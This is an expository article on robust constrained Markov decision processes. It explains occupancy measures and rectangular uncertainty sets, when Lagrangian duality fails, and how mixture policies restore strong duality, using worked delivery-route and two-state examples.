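# Robust constrained Markov decision processes: when worst-case safe policy optimisation reduces to a tractable problem

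## What does a robust constrained MDP ask for, and what would count as a tractable equivalent?

A robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) is a model of repeated choice in which the decision-maker must keep certain long-run costs below fixed limits without knowing exactly how the environment will respond. Solving it means finding the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the best worst-case performance among those that respect every limit in every environment of a given set. Researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of software agents by trial and error), operations research and control theory use it to define safety when a simulator is only roughly right. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone whose battery runs out in flight because the real world differs from the training environment. *Near-Optimal Policy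 Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that must keep its distance from obstacles whatever the road, the weather or the state of its parts.

The robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) combines two older models. Constrained MDPs, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph is the usual reference, limit costs but assume a known environment. Robust MDPs drop that assumption but have no cost limits. They go back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, and Iyengar and then Nilim and El Ghaoui gave them their modern form around 2005. Efficient algorithms exist for constrained MDPs and, under a structural assumption, for robust ones. For RCMDPs, however, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that even deciding whether a safe stationary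 policy exists is NP-hard, which rules out a general polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Much of the literature therefore tries to rewrite the RCMDP as an easier problem. Judging whether the two problems are "equivalent" requires some definitions and a decision about what has to stay the same.

### One known environment, with and without limits

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition kernel $P$. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state $s$, picks an action $a$, pays a cost $c(s,a)$ and lands in a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A cost at step $t$ carries the weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, so the expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is

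$$J_P(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

with the first state drawn from a starting distribution $\mu$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)=10$. Many papers maximise rewards instead; a reward is a cost with its sign reversed.

A policy may consult the whole past, in which case it is history-dependent. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and gives each action a probability there, and a deterministic stationary policy names a single action per state. With one kernel and one cost, memory and randomness buy nothing: some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and from every starting state at once. The reason lies in the Bellman equation,

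$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the lowest cost achievable from $s$. It splits a problem over infinitely many steps into one small minimisation per state. Value iteration starts from any guess for $V$ and computes the right-hand side again and again. In his lecture notes, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$ and takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations, for $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions. At $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds cut the error by a factor of a hundred. Methods of this family go by the name of dynamic programming.

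Limits on further costs call for another route. Let the occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ be the discounted frequency with which a policy visits the pair $(s,a)$: the sum over all steps $t$ of $\gamma^t$ times the probability of being in $s$ and choosing $a$ at that step. (Some papers multiply it by $1-\gamma$, so that it sums to one.) The cost of the policy is then a plain weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, which is linear in $d$ even though it is far from linear in the action probabilities. And the possible occupancy measures are exactly the non-negative solutions of a balance equation for every state $s'$:

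$$\sum_a d(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The left side is the discounted time spent in $s'$, and the right side is the discounted flow into it. These linear equations define a convex polytope, and each point $d$ in it determines a stationary policy, $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_b d(s,b)$.

A constrained MDP (CMDP) has an objective cost $c_0$, further costs $c_1,\dots,c_N$ and limits $b_1,\dots,b_N$. In terms of occupancy measures it is a linear programme:

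$$\min_{d\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c_0(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,c_n(s,a)\le b_n\ \text{ for every } n,$$

together with the balance equations. The programme has $|S||A|$ variables, and each limit adds just one row, so a standard solver finishes in polynomial time. Stationary policies still suffice, because a history-dependent policy produces no occupancy measure that a stationary one could not produce as well. Deterministic policies do not suffice any more. The cheapest way to meet a limit is often to randomise between a cheap risky action and a dear safe one.

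### Uncertain transitions

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$, and the cost of a policy is its worst cost over that set, $\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_P(\pi)$. In practice the set usually comes from data, as estimated transition frequencies with a confidence interval around each. If the set contains the true kernel with probability 95%, the robust policy's true cost is no higher than its worst-case cost with at least that probability, a result Grand-Clément sets as an exercise. Researchers often describe the maximisation as the move of an imaginary adversary, or "nature", who knows the policy and picks the kernel. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) develops the theory as a game of this kind.

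The problem's difficulty depends on how freely the adversary may combine transitions. For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even evaluating a single given policy is NP-hard. The usual remedy is rectangularity, which means that the adversary's choices at different places are independent. Suilen and colleagues illustrate it with three uncertain probabilities, two for different actions in the same state and one for a different state. If each may take any value between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the others are, the set is (s,a)-rectangular, meaning the adversary chooses the transitions of each state-action pair independently. If instead the probability under one action must be exactly twice the probability under the other action in that state, the choices depend on each other within the state but not across states, so the set is only s-rectangular. If the probability in the different state must also match,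 the set is not rectangular at all.

Under (s,a)-rectangularity the set is a product of sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, one for each pair, and the Bellman equation survives with a maximisation inside it:

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

The inner problem is small. With interval bounds, for example, the adversary puts as much probability as the bounds allow on the next states with the highest cost. Because its choice at one state-action pair doesn't restrict its choices at others, a single kernel is worst from all states at once, and one vector $V$ can store the resulting values. Value iteration still works and reduces the error at the same rate as before, and some deterministic stationary policy is again optimal.

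With an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transitions for all actions in a state together, before the decision-maker randomly draws an action. The equation then minimises over action probabilities and maximises over the adversary's joint choice, and the best policy may have to randomise. The shape of the set also matters here. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that an optimal robust policy can be computed in polynomial time, assuming the set is convex as well as rectangular.

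A known drawback of rectangular sets is that they can include environments that will never occur, which makes policies too cautious. For example, bad weather may make every road slippery at once, but a rectangular set permits any combination of slippery and dry roads. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, use r-rectangular sets, in which every transition distribution is a fixed blend of $r$ uncertain factors and the adversary chooses the factors independently. Two states can then share one unknown distribution, and they show that a robust optimum remains efficiently computable. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets are compatible with dynamic programming in full generality. The r-rectangular sets are compatible when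 costs do not depend on the next state, but each policy then has the same worst-case cost as it would over a suitable rectangular set containing the original, so the gain in realism is smaller than it looks.

In the efficient cases, as Kitamura and colleagues (2026) summarise them, an algorithm can find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the length of the uncertainty set's description.

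### The robust constrained problem

Now put limits and uncertain transitions together. Write $J_0(\pi)$ for the worst-case objective cost of a policy and $J_n(\pi)$ for its worst-case cost in constraint $n$. The RCMDP is

$$\min_{\pi}\ J_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_n(\pi)\le b_n\ \text{ for every } n,\qquad\text{where}\quad J_n(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}J_{c_n,P}(\pi)$$

and $J_{c_n,P}(\pi)$ is the expected discounted total of cost $c_n$ under kernel $P$. Keeping the worst case below a limit is the same as keeping the cost below it under every kernel in the set. If the set holds a single kernel, the problem is a CMDP; if $N=0$, it is a robust MDP. The feature to watch is that there are $N+1$ separate maximisations over the same set, and nothing requires them to land on the same kernel.

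A small example shows this. A delivery vehicle chooses once between a fast route and a slow route. The day is either type A, with heavy traffic that delays everyone but is not dangerous, or type B, with empty, icy roads. Each entry below is a pair (delay, hazard), and worst-case hazard must not exceed 2.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | (6, 0) | (2, 4) |
| Slow | (8, 0) | (7, 1) |

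This example is an MDP with one decision state. From there, the vehicle moves to a state that depends on the environment, incurs its costs there and stops. The figures are discounted totals. A stationary policy is a single number $p$, the probability of taking the fast route.

Expected delay is $6p+8(1-p)=8-2p$ in A and $2p+7(1-p)=7-5p$ in B. Delay is larger in A for every $p$ between 0 and 1, so $J_0=8-2p$. Expected hazard is zero in A and $4p+(1-p)=1+3p$ in B, so $J_1=1+3p$. The limit requires $1+3p\le 2$, so $p\le 1/3$. Worst-case delay falls as $p$ rises, so the optimum is $p=1/3$, with a worst-case delay of $22/3\approx 7.33$. The only safe deterministic policy is "always slow", and its worst-case delay is 8, so randomising reduces the worst-case delay by $2/3$.

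The formulas for $J_0$ and $J_1$ also hold for the (s,a)-rectangular version of the set, where the adversary can pick A for one route and B for the other, because delay is worse in A on both routes and hazard is worse in B on both. The example's behaviour therefore doesn't depend on any dependence between transitions.

At the optimum, the vehicle faces delay $22/3$ and hazard 0 in environment A, and delay $16/3$ and hazard 2 in environment B. The RCMDP reports the worst value of each, ($22/3$, 2), although neither environment produces both. This is correct, because the guarantees on delay and hazard each have to hold separately. But the lack of a single environment that produces both values is where the methods for the two halves of the problem diverge.

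### Why the two methods do not combine

With one kernel there is a convenient trick for handling an objective and a constraint together: add them. A weighted sum of delay and hazard is itself a cost, so a constrained problem with a fixed weight on the constraint becomes an ordinary MDP. Wang and colleagues point out that the trick fails for worst cases. In the example at $p=1/3$, the worst-case delay plus the worst-case hazard is $22/3+2=28/3$. If one adds the two costs first and then looks for the worst environment, the total is $22/3+0$ in A and $16/3+2$ in B, which is $22/3$ both times. The sum of two worst cases is larger than the worst case of the sum, because a single adversary cannot be in A for the delay and in B for the hazard. (Equality would return if the same kernel were worst for both.)

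The linear programme runs into a related obstacle. Its balance equations contain $P$, so an occupancy measure belongs to one kernel, and a problem that weighs delay under A and hazard under B needs two of them, $d_A$ and $d_B$. They must also come from the same policy. Since the policy is the ratio $d(s,a)/\sum_b d(s,b)$, this demands

$$d_A(s,a)\sum_b d_B(s,b)=d_B(s,a)\sum_b d_A(s,b)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

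which multiplies unknowns by unknowns and so is no longer linear. In the delivery example the difficulty is invisible. There is only one decision state, the vehicle visits it exactly once in either environment, and the condition shrinks to "the same $p$ in both". It bites from the second decision onwards, when the chance of reaching a state depends on the policy and the kernel together. A different way of seeing the trouble is to keep just one occupancy measure per policy, the one under that policy's own worst kernel. Wang and colleagues construct a robust MDP in which the set of all these measures is not convex. The standard proof that a CMDP can be solved through its Lagrangian (the objective plus weighted constraint violations) relies on convexity at exactly this point, and so it does not carry over.

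Dynamic programming needs a single number per state to compare actions. It returns "fast" if only the robust delay counts (6 against 8) and "slow" if only the robust hazard counts (1 against 4), but the correct policy mixes the two in a ratio of one to two. In larger problems, the right action in one state also depends on how much of the hazard allowance the policy uses up in other states. The best plan from a given state onwards then need not be part of the best plan overall, which violates the principle of optimality behind the Bellman equation. This already happens in a CMDP, but a linear programme can still solve it. The linear programme fails for a robust MDP, where dynamic programming works. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) compare both methods across all four models and find neither suitable for the RCMDP.

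### What "equivalent" can mean

Papers that propose a different problem to solve instead tend to treat three claims as one: that the new problem has the same optimal value, that it has the same optimal policies, and that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time. Any of these can be true without the others.

Even in an ordinary MDP, a method can find the exact optimal value and still give a wrong policy. One can compute $V$ by a linear programme whose variables are the values $V(s)$ and whose constraints are the Bellman equation relaxed to inequalities. Grand-Clément gives a five-state instance in which the programme optimises only the value of the starting state. It correctly finds the best achievable return, $1/2$, but it has several optimal solutions, since the value of a state off the best path can be wrong without affecting the objective. In one of these solutions, two actions look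 equally good at the start, and a decision-maker who picks the wrong one gets a return of $1/4$. Putting positive weight on every state in the objective fixes this. In general, though, a proof that two optimal values agree does not show that a good policy can be read off the solution. A reformulation that changes the optimal value but keeps the optimal policy is harmless. For example, measuring delay in half-minutes instead of minutes doubles the optimal value and leaves $p=1/3$ unchanged.

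A rewriting can also preserve everything and help with nothing. The RCMDP is equivalent to

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big[J_0(\pi)+\sum_n\lambda_n\big(J_n(\pi)-b_n\big)\Big],$$

where the multipliers $\lambda_n$ are weights on the constraints. If a policy breaks a limit, the inner maximum is infinite; if it breaks none, the best choice is to have every term of the sum equal to zero, and $J_0(\pi)$ remains. Value and policies are therefore the same as before, and so is the difficulty. Algorithms generally work with the opposite order, maximum outside and minimum inside, which need not have the same value. Conversely, plenty of tractable problems are inexact. Planning for environment A alone is a CMDP, solvable at once, and its answer is to take the fast route always. In environment B that policy has a hazard of 4, twice the limit.

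"Solvable in polynomial time" should not require finding an exact optimum, because a computer may only be able to approximate it. Grand-Clément gives a robust MDP with two states, two actions, whole-number costs and bounds, and $\gamma=1/2$, in which every optimal stationary policy contains an irrational probability; the optimum plays one action with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) therefore call a policy $\varepsilon$-optimal for an RCMDP if its worst-case objective is at most $\varepsilon$ above the optimum and it exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. In the delivery example with $\varepsilon=0.3$, this admits every $p$ from about 0.18 to 0.43, and the hazard at the top of that range is 2.3.

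Even a small excess over a safety limit may be unacceptable. The paper's remedy is to aim for a slightly stricter limit, $b_n-\varepsilon$. In the example, this moves the optimum to $p=(1-\varepsilon)/3$ and adds a modest $2\varepsilon/3$ to the delay. The remedy works only if some policy can meet the stricter limit, which may not be true when there are few safe policies.

### Equivalent over which policies?

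Every claim of this sort also refers to a class of policies, and the choice of class can change the optimum, as another example from Grand-Clément's notes shows. A decision-maker returns to the same state every second step and chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state and the other to a bad state, and the two possible kernels differ in which action leads to which state. Each visit to the bad state has a cost of 1 (the notes instead reward visits to the good state, which is equivalent). The best stationary policy is to toss a fair coin every time, which has a worst-case cost of about 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. With a history-dependent policy, the decision-maker can toss the coin once, observe which state the chosen action leads to, and take the safe action from then on, which reduces the worst-case cost to 0.45.

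The set in this example is not convex because it contains only two kernels. In convex rectangular robust MDPs, memory gives no advantage, but we can't assume the same for RCMDPs. In a CMDP, we can replace a history-dependent policy with a stationary one that has the same occupancy measure, but the replacement depends on the kernel, so a stationary policy that matches the original under A may not match it under B. Kitamura and colleagues (2024) consider only stationary policies for simplicity, while acknowledging that other policies can do better in general robust problems.

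A mixture policy draws one stationary policy at random at the start and keeps to it, which is different from averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state. Suppose a traveller can reach a goal by going left twice or right twice, but changing direction leads to a dead end. Drawing one of the two plans at random always reaches the goal, whereas averaging them means tossing a coin at each junction, which leads to the dead end half of the time. Grand-Clément uses a similar case to show that cost is not a convex function of the policy. Under a single kernel, the occupancy-measure argument shows that for any mixture there is a stationary policy that does as well. That argument is again unavailable under several kernels.

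For mixtures, it also matters whether the adversary picks the kernel before or after the policy is drawn, because a theorem can be true in one case and false in the other. In the example with the good and the bad state, "always the first action" and "always the second action" each have a worst-case cost of about 4.74. If the adversary picks before the draw, an even mixture of the two costs half as much, about 2.37, under any kernel. If the adversary picks after the draw, the mixture's worst-case cost is still about 4.74.

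None of these distinctions affects the delivery example. There is only one decision, with no history before it, and drawing a route at the start is the same as tossing a coin at the junction. Each route has its worst delay in A and its worst hazard in B whether the adversary moves early or late. The optimum is therefore $p=1/3$, with value $22/3$, for all three classes of policy, so if a reformulation gives a different number, the choice of policy class is not the cause.

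## When does the Lagrangian have the same optimum as the constrained problem?

The Lagrangian of an RCMDP replaces hard limits with prices. It adds to the worst-case objective cost a charge of $\lambda_n$ for each unit by which constraint $n$ exceeds its limit, and a credit at the same rate for each unit below it:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_0(\pi)+\sum_n\lambda_n\big(J_n(\pi)-b_n\big),\qquad \lambda_n\ge 0.$$

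The earlier min-max form, which chooses the policy first and the multipliers second, reproduces the RCMDP exactly, but practical methods reverse the order. They fix the multipliers, minimise $L$ over policies with no limits left to respect, and then adjust the multipliers to raise that minimum as far as possible. The result is the dual value

$$D^*=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \min_\pi\ L(\pi,\lambda).$$

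The reversed order can only give a lower bound, a fact known as weak duality. Take any safe policy $\pi$ and any multipliers. Every term $\lambda_n(J_n(\pi)-b_n)$ is zero or negative, so

$$\min_{\pi'}L(\pi',\lambda)\ \le\ L(\pi,\lambda)\ \le\ J_0(\pi).$$

The left side does not depend on $\pi$ and the right side does not depend on $\lambda$, so $D^*$ is at most the constrained optimum. The difference is the duality gap, and strong duality means it is zero. Even with a gap, a safe policy whose worst-case cost is within 0.05 of $D^*$ is also within 0.05 of the optimum.

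In the delivery example there is no gap. The Lagrangian is $8-2p+\lambda(3p-1)$, which is linear in $p$. Its minimum over $p$ is $6+2\lambda$, at $p=1$, when $\lambda<2/3$, and $8-\lambda$, at $p=0$, when $\lambda>2/3$. This minimum is largest at $\lambda=2/3$, where it equals the constrained optimum, $22/3$. At $\lambda=2/3$, however, the Lagrangian equals $22/3$ for every $p$, including $p=1$, whose hazard is 4. A solver that returns an arbitrary minimiser may therefore return an unsafe policy even though the optimal value is correct. To recover $p=1/3$, the solver must also require that the limit hold with equality.

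### The proof for one known environment

Strong duality for ordinary CMDPs is a classical result. Wang and colleagues note that it holds because the set of occupancy measures is convex and some policy stays strictly below every limit (Slater's condition). The proof has three steps, and only the first relies on there being a single kernel.

Let $A$ be the set of all vectors $(u_1,\dots,u_N,t)$ for which some policy has $J_n-b_n\le u_n$ for every $n$ and $J_0\le t$. Here $J_n-b_n$ is how far the policy is above limit $n$ (negative if it is below), and $J_0$ is its objective cost. The set $A$ is convex. If two policies have occupancy measures $d$ and $d'$, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, then the weighted average $\alpha d+(1-\alpha)d'$ satisfies the balance equations, because they are linear, so it is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. Costs are also linear in the occupancy measure,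 so this policy's costs are the same weighted averages of the original two policies' costs.

Now let $v^*$ be the constrained optimum. The point $(0,\dots,0,v^*)$ belongs to $A$, but no point $(0,\dots,0,t)$ with $t<v^*$ does, so it lies on the boundary. At a boundary point of a convex set there is always a hyperplane with the whole set on one side. In other words, there are weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ and $w$, not all zero, such that

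$$\sum_n\lambda_n u_n+w\,t\ \ge\ w\,v^*\quad\text{for every point of } A.$$

None of the weights is negative, because $A$ contains points with arbitrarily large values in each coordinate.

It remains to exclude $w=0$. In that case $\sum_n\lambda_n u_n$ would be non-negative throughout $A$. But a strictly safe policy has every $u_n$ below zero, and at least one $\lambda_n$ is positive, so the sum is negative there. Hence $w>0$, and after dividing by it we get $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge v^*$ for every policy $\pi$. The dual value is therefore at least $v^*$, and by weak duality it is at most $v^*$. (In a finite CMDP, linear programming duality gives the same conclusion without Slater's condition.)

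### What changes when every cost has its own worst kernel

The second and third steps don't involve a kernel, so they would still hold for an RCMDP if $A$ were convex. The first step is the problem, because the stationary policy that reproduces an average of occupancy measures depends on the kernel. The objective requires a policy that reproduces the average under the objective's worst kernel, and each constraint requires one that does so under that constraint's worst kernel. In general, no single policy meets all of these requirements.

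Wang and colleagues write that they at first expected robust constrained problems to have no duality gap either, since robust MDPs and constrained MDPs are both well behaved. They changed their minds because of an example in which the set of worst-case occupancy measures is non-convex, and they say only that strong duality may fail. They then use the dual problem as a bound on the original.

For one constraint and per-step costs between 0 and 1, they also prove that the best multiplier lies between 0 and $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which some policy stays below the limit. A short argument that doesn't need strong duality halves this range. The strictly safe policy has $L\le 1/(1-\gamma)-\lambda\zeta$, while at $\lambda=0$ the minimum of $L$ is at least zero, so no multiplier above $1/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$ can improve on $\lambda=0$. An algorithm can therefore search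 a finite interval for the multiplier, although the interval becomes long when $\zeta$ is small.

The standard proof requires $A$ to be convex, but duality can hold without convexity because a non-convex $A$ can still have a supporting hyperplane at the point corresponding to the constrained optimum. Showing that duality fails therefore takes an example in which the primal and dual optimal values are both worked out.

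### A two-state counterexample

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, starting in $s_0$. In $s_0$, action $a_0$ stays put, and action $a_1$ moves to $s_1$ with probability $q$ and otherwise stays. Every action in $s_1$ leads back to $s_0$. Only $q$ is uncertain, and it lies between $1/4$ and $3/4$, so the uncertainty set is convex and (s,a)-rectangular, which is as favourable as such sets get. The discount factor is $1/2$.

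In the original, the objective rewards time in $s_0$ and the constraint requires at least $\rho$ discounted steps in $s_1$. Since the discounted times in the two states add up to $1/(1-\gamma)=2$, this is equivalent to an objective cost of 1 per step in $s_1$, a constraint cost of 1 per step in $s_0$, and a limit $b_1=2-\rho$. For example, a machine could be at work in $s_0$ and in the workshop in $s_1$. Its owner wants to minimise its time in the workshop, but a safety rule limits its time at work.

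A stationary policy is one number $x$, the probability of $a_1$ in $s_0$. The discounted time in $s_1$ is $2xq/(2+xq)$ and the time in $s_0$ is $4/(2+xq)$. The first is largest when $q=3/4$ and the second when $q=1/4$, hence

$$J_0(x)=\frac{6x}{8+3x},\qquad J_1(x)=\frac{16}{8+x}.$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate the gap with $\rho=1$ and report a size of $21/22$. But no policy is safe for that $\rho$, because even a policy that always tries to leave guarantees only $2/9$ of a discounted step in $s_1$. The formula for the optimal policy then gives a probability of 8. The reported gap also has the wrong sign: it puts the optimal reward above its dual bound, which contradicts weak duality. The same formulas do give a gap when the threshold is achievable, for example with $\rho=1/9$, where the limit is $b_1=17/9$.

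The limit then requires $x\ge 8/17$. Workshop time rises with $x$, so the best safe policy is $x=8/17$, with $J_0=3/10$. For the dual value, look at

$$L(x,\lambda)=\frac{6x}{8+3x}+\lambda\Big(\frac{16}{8+x}-\frac{17}{9}\Big).$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, this either falls, rises, or rises and then falls. Its minimum is therefore at an endpoint, either $\lambda/9$ at $x=0$ or $6/11-\lambda/9$ at $x=1$. The smaller of these values is largest when they are equal, at $\lambda=27/11$, so the dual value is $3/11$. The gap is $3/10-3/11=3/110\approx 0.027$, which is one eleventh of the optimum.

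| Policy | $J_0$ | $J_1$ (limit $17/9\approx1.889$) | $L$ at $\lambda=27/11$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave, $x=0$ | 0 | 2 | $3/11$ |
| Best safe stationary policy, $x=8/17$ | $3/10$ | $17/9$ | $3/10$ |
| Always try to leave, $x=1$ | $6/11$ | $16/9$ | $3/11$ |
| Toss a coin at the start between $x=0$ and $x=1$ | $3/11$ | $17/9$ | $3/11$ |

The convexity argument fails in the last row of the table. With $q=3/4$, the stationary policy with the same workshop time as the coin toss is $x=8/19$, which is slightly unsafe, with $J_1=1.9$. With $q=1/4$, the stationary policy with the same working time as the coin toss is $x=8/17$, which has an objective value above $3/11$. If $q$ were known, the two policies would coincide, working time and workshop time would trade off one for one, and the optimum would be $1/9$ with no gap.

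The gap of 0.027 grows with the horizon. With $\gamma=0.9$, the same range for $q$ and a requirement of 0.85 discounted steps in $s_1$, the optimum is 2.18 and the dual value is 1.86. The policies differ more than the values do. No multiplier makes $x=8/17$ a minimiser of the Lagrangian. A method that minimises exactly at each multiplier produces only "never leave", which is unsafe, and "always try to leave", whose cost is 82% higher than necessary. Weak duality alone therefore does not make a solution of the dual safe, and Wang and colleagues prove separately that the policies their algorithm approaches are safe.

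Ma and colleagues say that Wang's method assumes strong duality. This is a little unfair, since Wang's paper warns that strong duality may not hold and claims convergence only to stationary points. Ma and colleagues are careful about their own result, acknowledging that a duality gap does not rule out reaching the optimum with some method that updates the policy and multipliers together. Their own method drops the multipliers and works on the constrained problem directly.

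### Drawing a whole policy at random

The coin toss in the table meets the limit exactly and attains the dual value. This is no accident. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, restore duality by enlarging the class of policies in just this way. They allow mixture policies, which draw a deterministic policy $\pi_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ afresh in each episode, and define the worst-case cost of a mixture as the average of its members' worst cases,

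$$J_n(\alpha)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,J_n(\pi_i).$$

Every cost is now linear in the weights $\alpha$, whatever the uncertainty set, and the weights form a convex set. The first step of the CMDP proof therefore holds by construction and the other two apply unchanged, so there is no duality gap if some mixture is strictly safe. The mixture problem is a linear programme with one variable per deterministic policy. Its $|A|^{|S|}$ variables are too many to solve it directly at any realistic size, but it has only $N+1$ rows, so some optimal mixture uses at most $N+1$ policies. With one limit, two policies are enough, as in the workshop example.

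The definition assumes that the adversary moves after the draw. Real environments seldom react to the outcome of a private draw, but the assumption is conservative because the worst case of an average never exceeds the average of the worst cases. Duality also holds if the adversary must commit before the draw, since each cost is then a maximum of functions linear in $\alpha$ and hence convex in $\alpha$, which is sufficient for the proof.

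The same argument applies when the policy is drawn from all stationary policies. For fixed multipliers, the Lagrangian of a mixture is an average over its members, so mixing cannot lower the minimum, and $D^*$ is unchanged. Mixing can lower the constrained optimum, which by strong duality then equals $D^*$. Given a strictly safe policy, the Lagrangian dual of an RCMDP therefore computes the optimum over mixtures of stationary policies, with an adversary who sees which policy is drawn. The duality gap is the amount by which the optimum rises when the agent must commit to one stationary policy.

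### From duality to an algorithm

Zhang and colleagues turn their duality result into a repeated game between a policy player and a multiplier player, with these steps in each round (stated here for costs):

1. Given the current multipliers $\lambda_t$, the policy player finds a policy $\pi_t$ that minimises $L(\pi,\lambda_t)$.
2. The multiplier player raises the price of the limits that $\pi_t$ breaks and lowers the others, by any online learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed multipliers in hindsight.
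3. The algorithm forms the equal-weight mixture of all policies so far and the average of all multipliers so far. It computes the highest Lagrangian value that any multipliers achieve against this mixture and the lowest value that any policy achieves against these multipliers, and stops when the two differ by less than a tolerance $\omega$.

With a standard learning rule and bounded multipliers, this takes on the order of $1/\omega^2$ rounds. It relies on linearity, because the average of the Lagrangian values over the rounds has to equal the Lagrangian value of the mixture. In the workshop example, the policy player chooses "never leave" when $\lambda$ is below $27/11$ and "always try to leave" when it is above. The individual policies never converge, but their mixture converges to the fair coin.

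The first step takes the most computation, because worst cases from different kernels do not combine into a single cost. Zhang and colleagues prove that their framework converges for general (s,a)-rectangular sets, given a solver for this step, and they supply an efficient solver for one case.

That case combines two assumptions. The uncertainty set is an R-contamination set, in which the next state follows a known nominal kernel with probability $1-\beta$ and is the adversary's free choice with probability $\beta$. And there is a fail state, from which no policy can escape, where the objective and every constraint are as bad as they can be for ever. The adversary then always chooses the fail state, no matter which cost it is trying to maximise. Measured in rewards, as in the paper, the fail state is worth zero, so the combined value $v$ of a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ satisfies

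$$v(s)=r_\lambda(s,a)+\gamma(1-\beta)\sum_{s'}P^{o}(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

where $P^{o}$ is the nominal kernel and $r_\lambda$ is the weighted sum of the objective and constraint rewards. This is an ordinary Bellman equation with a smaller discount factor. For example, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\beta\approx 0.05$ give $0.90$, which halves the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ from 20 steps to 10. The limits themselves keep their original values, so the change is more than a rescaling.

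The reduction is neat, but mixtures contribute little to its success. Once a single kernel is worst for every cost and every policy, the problem is a CMDP, and strong duality already holds over stationary policies. The two assumptions remove the differences between the worst kernels that caused the duality gap.

For other sets, the obstacle is the step in which value iteration improves a policy. Standard methods keep one number per state and choose the best action in each state separately, which is called acting greedily. Zhang and colleagues state a theorem that, for the weighted sum, no update rule of this kind can in general both shrink errors by the factor $\gamma$ in each round and converge to the correct value. Their printed proof is flawed because its Lagrangian subtracts the constraint term, which should be added for an "at least" constraint. With the sign corrected, their numerical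 example no longer produces a contradiction.

The theorem's conclusion still holds, as a smaller example shows. Suppose a state $s$ has one action, after which the adversary picks state $y$ or $z$, and the process ends there with a final pair of costs (objective, constraint). One policy incurs $(1,0)$ in $y$ and $(0,1)$ in $z$. Another incurs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in both. With $\lambda=1$, the combined cost is 1 in both states under either policy. But at $s$ the first policy's worst cases add up to $2\gamma$, because the adversary picks $y$ for the objective and $z$ for the constraint, while the second policy's add up to only $\gamma$. The two policies act identically in $s$ and have identical combined values in every later state, so an update that shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ would have to give them the same value at $s$, which they don't have. This rules out greedy updates of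 a single combined number, but not methods that keep track of more per state, which the paper suggests as a direction.

### Is it still the same problem?

Ma and colleagues object that Zhang's result addresses a different problem. The classical constrained problem optimises over all policies that randomise each action separately, whereas Zhang optimises over distributions on deterministic policies, drawing one policy per episode. The two papers are compatible on this point, because strong duality can hold for the second class even if the first has a duality gap.

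Whether a mixture of deterministic policies is an acceptable solution depends on what the limit protects. Anyone who can run a deterministic policy can also run a mixture, since it takes only one random number at the start of each episode. If the mixture is safe and does better on the objective, there seems little reason to exclude it by definition. But in the workshop example, the coin toss meets the limit of $17/9$ only as an average over episodes. In half of them the machine follows "never leave" and spends 2 discounted steps at work in every environment of the set. The stationary policy $x=8/17$ also meets its limit only in expectation, but that expectation is the same in each episode. For a large fleet of machines, or a long series of short episodes, the average over draws may be exactly what the operator cares about. For one machine with one long run it is a weak assurance, because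 the policy is drawn only once.

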